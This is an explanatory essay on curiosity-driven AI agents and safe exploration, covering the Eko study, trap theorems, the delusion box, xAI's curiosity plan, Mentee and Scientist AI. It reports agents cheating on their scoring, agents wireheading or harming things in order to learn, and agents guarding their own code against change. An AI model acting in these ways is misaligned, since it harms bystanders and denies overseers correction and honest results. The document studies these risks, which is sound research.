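The prompts to continue are a greater problem for measuring how long curiosity lasts. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the system replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The study is good evidence that a capable agent will choose varied activities when something keeps it going, but it can't show that the agent would have continued on its own for 30 hours.

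The agents stored what they learned in notes, which also limits the conclusions. The language model's weights never changed, so this experience didn't alter how it perceives a situation or which ideas it generates before it reads its files. The notes grew at a roughly steady rate, and the agents seldom deleted anything. More text could mean more rules about the island or just a longer list of drawings, so the length of the notes doesn't measure their scope.

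### How long each study lasted

| Study | Length | Whether exploration levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| People in Crafter | Up to 20 minutes | State entropy did, while achievements and total empowerment kept rising |
| Trained agents in Crafter | 1 million steps | State entropy did, and total empowerment kept rising |
| Mantiuk and colleagues, simple grid agent | 10,000 steps | The empowerment agent stopped at once, and the information-gain agent found the most states |
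| Mantiuk and colleagues, DreamerV3 | 1 million steps | The empowerment agent stayed in its first room, and the novelty agent kept returning to a few states |
| Eko | 30 hours, in one-hour sessions | Some agents rested or mainly drew patterns, but one first reached the Spire in the last hour |

None of these studies shows what happens when a curious agent has unlimited time in a world where it still has more to learn. The people in Crafter quit early or ran out of time, prompts kept Eko going, and the grids were small enough for an agent to explore fully. Theory predicts that a reward for information gain will fade in a fixed world. So an agent that starts to explore less may have learned everything within its reach, or it may have lost interest while there was more to find.

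### A test for a finished world

Researchers could separate these explanations by copying an agent after its exploration levels off and changing the world for some of the copies. Before the run, they would hide several rules in the world and check that another explorer can discover them. If the agent stops with some of these rules still undiscovered, the world wasn't finished. Otherwise, the test would continue with four groups of copies:

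1. The first group stays in the unchanged world.
2. The second gets a new rule that it can learn, such as a block that has become magnetic, and nobody tells it about the change.
3. The third gets an equally noticeable change with nothing to learn, such as a lamp that flashes at random.
4. The fourth gets the magnetic block and a task that requires using it.

Researchers should give all the copies the same prompts and resets, and run each version several times because behaviour varies so much between runs. They should compare both how much each group learns about the change and how much it moves around.

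| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Copies investigate the magnet and soon lose interest in the lamp | The agent had finished the old world and is still curious |
| Copies ignore the magnet unless a task requires it | The agent's curiosity has run out, or another preference outweighs it |
| Copies fail to learn about the magnet even with the task | The agent can't represent the new rule or can't gather the evidence for it |
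| Copies keep watching the lamp | The agent is seeking surprise, and its earlier exploration may have been partly due to noise |

The equivalent test in the three rooms is to open a fourth room with a new machine once the agent knows the setting of the first. An agent that seeks only information would go in, because its first look would again give it 0.53 bits. An agent that prefers darkness with probability 0.9 would stay in the sealed room. If it went to look when offered a large enough reward for naming the setting, we would know that it could investigate but had preferred not to. Removing its preference for darkness would then show whether it had any curiosity.

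Eko would be convenient to study because researchers can edit the script that sets the island's rules and copy an agent by copying its files. Cloos and colleagues put the model fees for all their runs at about $8,000. Researchers could add the magnet at hour 20, when several agents had settled into drawing, and repeat the test without the message telling the agents to continue.

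## Limiting what an information-seeking agent does to learn

The hourly resets on Eko's island undid whatever the agents did there. An agent exploring a real building has no such reset.

### When learning requires acting

How much of the world an agent models does not determine how much of it the agent changes. Astronomers model galaxies they cannot affect, and a language model can come to model more of the world while only predicting text. A robot lawnmower that represents only grass and walls can still run over a hedgehog.

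The first question bears on the second when an agent can get the information it seeks only by intervening. Suppose two lamps always match, each is on half the time, and either the first controls the second or the second controls the first. Watching them provides 0 bits of information about which lamp is in control, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. If the agent forces the first lamp on, the second will also be on if the first controls it, and otherwise will be on half the time. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, this experiment provides 0.31 bits on average, and repeating it would eventually provide nearly the full bit. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore has a reason to interfere with the lamps.

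Information gain also doesn't measure what an experiment destroys. Suppose the agent in the machine room can either look at the light and gain 0.531 bits, or break the machine open, read its setting and gain 1 bit. If it plans one step ahead, it will break the machine. A penalty for damage would prevent this only if it exceeded 0.469 bits. After one look, breaking the machine gains only 0.258 bits more than looking again, so the agent has the most incentive to do damage at the start, when it knows least.

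An agent doesn't need a curiosity reward to behave like this, since information is useful for many goals. METR and Redwood Research found that agents that misbehaved in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored so that they could cheat (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Exploration and traps

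Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that environments are ergodic, meaning that some policy will take an agent from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption and ask what happens to an agent that explores enough to succeed in any environment.

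Their agent is asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position. This requirement is weak in that an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no other policy would do better there.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent can never secure nearly maximal reward for the rest of time. They then prove that any event whatsoever either happens eventually or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. The argument has four steps:

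1. Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to try some course of action but stops trying it after a certain number of attempts.
2. Imagine a second environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to do well there too.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second, it keeps missing a reward it could have had, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. It must therefore try everything infinitely often.
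4. If some course of action has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing an event each time, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero.

If each attempt carries a 1% risk of the event, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding it over 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance over 500. The agent can avoid the event indefinitely only if the opportunities for it permanently end. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being unable to reach any situation that would destroy it.

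Cohen and colleagues review three agents with this kind of guarantee, two of which, BayesExp and Inq, explore by information gain. BayesExp explores ever more rarely, but that doesn't protect it, because it never stops exploring. Since BayesExp is optimal only on average over time, the conclusion for it is slightly weaker, namely that the event either happens or stops being *regularly* within reach. The theorem covers any event, so it applies as much to injuring a bystander as to the agent's own destruction.

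The result is about agents with unlimited time and a guarantee covering every computable environment. No practical agent has either, and one whose curiosity runs out may stop exploring before anything goes wrong. Incapacitation can also be harmless. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But an agent with broad abilities in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities to lose every means of destroying itself. They point out that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-harm.

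So the theorem is better read as a warning about goals than as a forecast. Where mistakes can be permanent, the goal of having an agent try everything is incompatible with safety.

### The delusion box

An agent might interfere with its own senses instead of investigating the world. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations. They compare four idealised agents, including an early version of the knowledge-seeking agent, from Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011).

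| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Its reward signal | Sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that indicate success | Produces those observations, if that is quicker than succeeding |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids relying on it |

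The first agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step without the box, out of a maximum of 1, it will use the box by the time it believes the box exists with probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a delusion box because it would write the false observations itself. Those observations would be consistent with every environment that contains a delusion box, so they couldn't help the agent work out which of those environments it is in. They would also block real observations that could help it do so.

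Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as arguments, not proofs, and this result depends on how the agent measures knowledge. Their agent seeks inputs with high entropy, which is reasonable if every possible environment is deterministic. If the box could produce truly random signals, the agent might be drawn to them, as it would be to the coin room. The later version that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed for environments with randomness should not be drawn to such signals. An agent rewarded for prediction error is even more vulnerable. Curious agents used the television with a button for random channels, which was in effect a delusion box.

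Agents with other goals might avoid the delusion box if designers defined those goals differently. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. The agent then gains nothing by faking an observation, as long as it knows the observation is fake. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one would have more basic problems, such as failing to recognize dangerous objects.

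Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Under simplified conditions, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because it can get maximal reward from the box as long as its code survives. The knowledge-seeking agent still prefers the real world, but it becomes more timid because it has to stay intact to keep choosing informative actions.

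They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports the claim that such an agent would do what its designers specified, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent would be safe. An agent that can't be satisfied with fake data has to keep getting real data, and one that must protect its code has a reason to resist people who want to change it.

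### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety strategy for his new company, xAI. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, partly because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He presented the idea tentatively, as the best he could come up with.

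In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander replied that xAI's plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. The plan can succeed only if developers can make an AI curious in the intended way, the AI finds people more interesting than the alternatives, its interest leads it to treat them well, and that interest lasts.

The first step is doubtful because many goals look like curiosity during training. Alexander imagines an AI that explores lost cities and icy moons while actually trying to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. As with the sealed room, an agent rewarded for having little uncertainty, instead of for reducing it, can do well by making its surroundings simpler. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* adds that instilling this kind of curiosity would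 be about as hard as instilling good values, and the result would be worse.

Musk's comparison of Earth with Mars is plausible to a point, since people are harder to predict than rocks. But random noise is even harder to predict, and a measure that ignores noise might still favour aspects of people that people themselves don't care about. In one of Alexander's examples, the AI grows fingers in vats because fingerprints turn out to be more complex than food culture.

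The third step fails most clearly. Scientists are interested in fruit flies, and their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. In the formula for information gain, watching a person differs from harming one only in how much the observer would learn, and the example of the broken machine shows that the observer can learn more by doing harm.

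How long an agent stays interested in a subject depends on what there is to learn. Alexander expects an AI to learn enough about flourishing humans and move on, or to study simulations that need few resources instead. A subject that never changes does run out of information. The best case for Musk's view is that humanity keeps changing, so destroying it would cut off a permanent source of new information. A patient agent would have a similar reason not to break a machine that switches settings at random.

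However, a lasting interest could lead the agent to interfere. If the agent could rebuild the switching machine to switch 10% of the time instead of 1%, the machine would generate 0.47 bits of new information per step instead of 0.08. Similarly, a curious AI might prefer people's lives to be more turbulent than they would choose. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* raises a related problem about resources: happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

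Alexander also points out that the plan is hard to undo. Someone who builds an AI that follows orders can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop, but an AI whose only goal is curiosity has no reason to obey. xAI has since adopted a safety framework, which the newsletter *AI #132 Part 2* calls "no good very bad". Curiosity might still be a good goal for an AI alongside others, and Alexander admires it as one, but it doesn't protect people by itself.

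### Fading bonuses and penalties

If curiosity alone doesn't keep an agent to harmless methods, designers have to add limits. The simplest is to let the curiosity reward fade, as information gain does in a world that doesn't change. The agent then interferes less as it learns, but it explores most at the beginning, when it knows least about what is dangerous.

A fading reward can also end exploration too soon. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of ½. A second button gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% chance that this time will never come. The agent values each step's reward at 0.9 times that of the step before. At the start, trying the second button once raises the average value from 0.50 to 0.59. If the agent first tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the button never giving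 a reward rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the button again, even if the rewards start at step 101. This behaviour leaves some things unknown, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable in a dangerous world.

Designers can instead give the agent preferences that outweigh information. Suppose an action has a probability $p$ of causing harm, and the designer sets the penalty for that harm at $C$ bits. The agent will go ahead if

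$$\mathrm{IG} > p\,C$$

A 1% risk of harm therefore needs a penalty of more than 100 bits to deter an agent that could learn 1 bit. The agent's total expected information gain can't exceed its prior entropy $H$, so a penalty above $H/p$ would deter any action with a risk of harm of at least $p$, however informative. Solomonoff's prior has infinite entropy, so for an agent that uses it, this method gives no penalty that is certain to be large enough.

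The penalty has to be for harm specifically, because a general preference for familiar observations, like the strong preference for darkness, stops harmless exploration too. The agent must also be able to represent the harm. The lawnmower can't avoid hedgehogs if it has no concept of them, whatever the penalty. Widening a model can therefore make an agent safer, by letting it recognise damage it would otherwise cause unknowingly.

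### Safe exploration

Other methods restrict how an agent explores. Cohen and colleagues sort the methods available in 2020 into four groups. The first group changes the agent's objective, for example to maximising the worst plausible reward instead of the average. In the second, the agent learns from demonstrations or asks for help. In the third, it explores in a simulator first, and in the fourth, it takes only actions from which it can probably return to its current state.

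The last method would prevent the agent from breaking the machine open, since it couldn't put the machine back as it was. But nearly every real action changes something permanently, if only by wearing down a floor, so someone has to decide which changes matter, which is the frame problem again. The agent also needs to know whether an action is reversible before trying it, and it may not know. If it treats every doubtful action as forbidden, its coverage won't extend beyond what it already understands.

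A simulator removes the danger, but the agent can learn only what the simulator contains. A driving simulator could also contain accidental rules, like the one about mid-jump throws on Eko's island, and an agent that relied on one of them would be wrong about real roads.

Worst-case objectives also tend to reduce exploration, because the worst plausible outcome is usually worse in an unfamiliar place than in a familiar one. All of these methods make an agent safer partly by keeping it away from situations that might widen its model.

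### Asking someone first

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it predicts will bring the most reward or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof relies on the prior-entropy limit, because Mentee would have to gain infinite information if it kept handing over at a steady rate.

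They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee's average score was higher than its mentor's. It was also higher than those of BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

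The guarantee makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee may still fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it has generalised badly from what it has seen. Mentee also hands control to the mentor based on how much there is to learn, not how much danger there is. The main drawback for widening its world model is that Mentee learns about the mentor's kind of behaviour and has no reason to investigate anything the mentor would never do.

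An overseer could instead let the agent explore and veto dangerous actions. This interferes less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer it where the overseer can recognise danger in time. They doubt that this will always be possible in complex environments, where a person might fail to recognise the danger in a disastrous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves.

### Modelling without acting

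Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose separating the model from the actions altogether in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One component of their "Scientist AI" generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own to be dangerous. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and is meant to leave out the goals.

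The system would still use information gain, but only to propose experiments. To estimate an experiment's value, it would draw a theory from those it considers plausible, simulate the result if that theory were true, and calculate how much the result would narrow down the theories. Another copy of the system would check the experiments for danger before people ran them. For the two lamps, the system could recommend forcing the first one on, and a person would decide whether to do so.

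Bengio and colleagues want the system to choose experiments as if its own computations were outside the world, so that it never considers plans that would alter its code or corrupt its sources of information. They don't assume that seeking information rules out such tampering.

Even a system that only predicts can influence events. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, which is developing the design, gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training the predictor on a fixed dataset, with no reward that depends on the effects of its predictions. The data also separate facts from people's claims, so that the predictor explains human goals without adopting them.

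Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much releasing it would raise the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that revealing that figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would push it towards that. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or misuse by people. The 2026 paper specifies what the method for sorting facts from claims must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method, so the safety argument is for a design that has not yet been tested as a working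 system.

The other drawback is reduced usefulness. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports the objections that people want agents and that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers the first by saying that the same predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a design for this in which a separate program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

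A Scientist AI could widen its scope by inventing theories with new unobserved causes, although Bengio and colleagues accept that it might never find the best theories. But its coverage would grow only as fast as people collected data. More computing power would improve the conclusions it drew from its data but wouldn't give it new observations. A laboratory could speed up data collection by automatically running every experiment the system proposed and feeding back the results, but Bengio and colleagues warn that this loop can turn the system into an agent.
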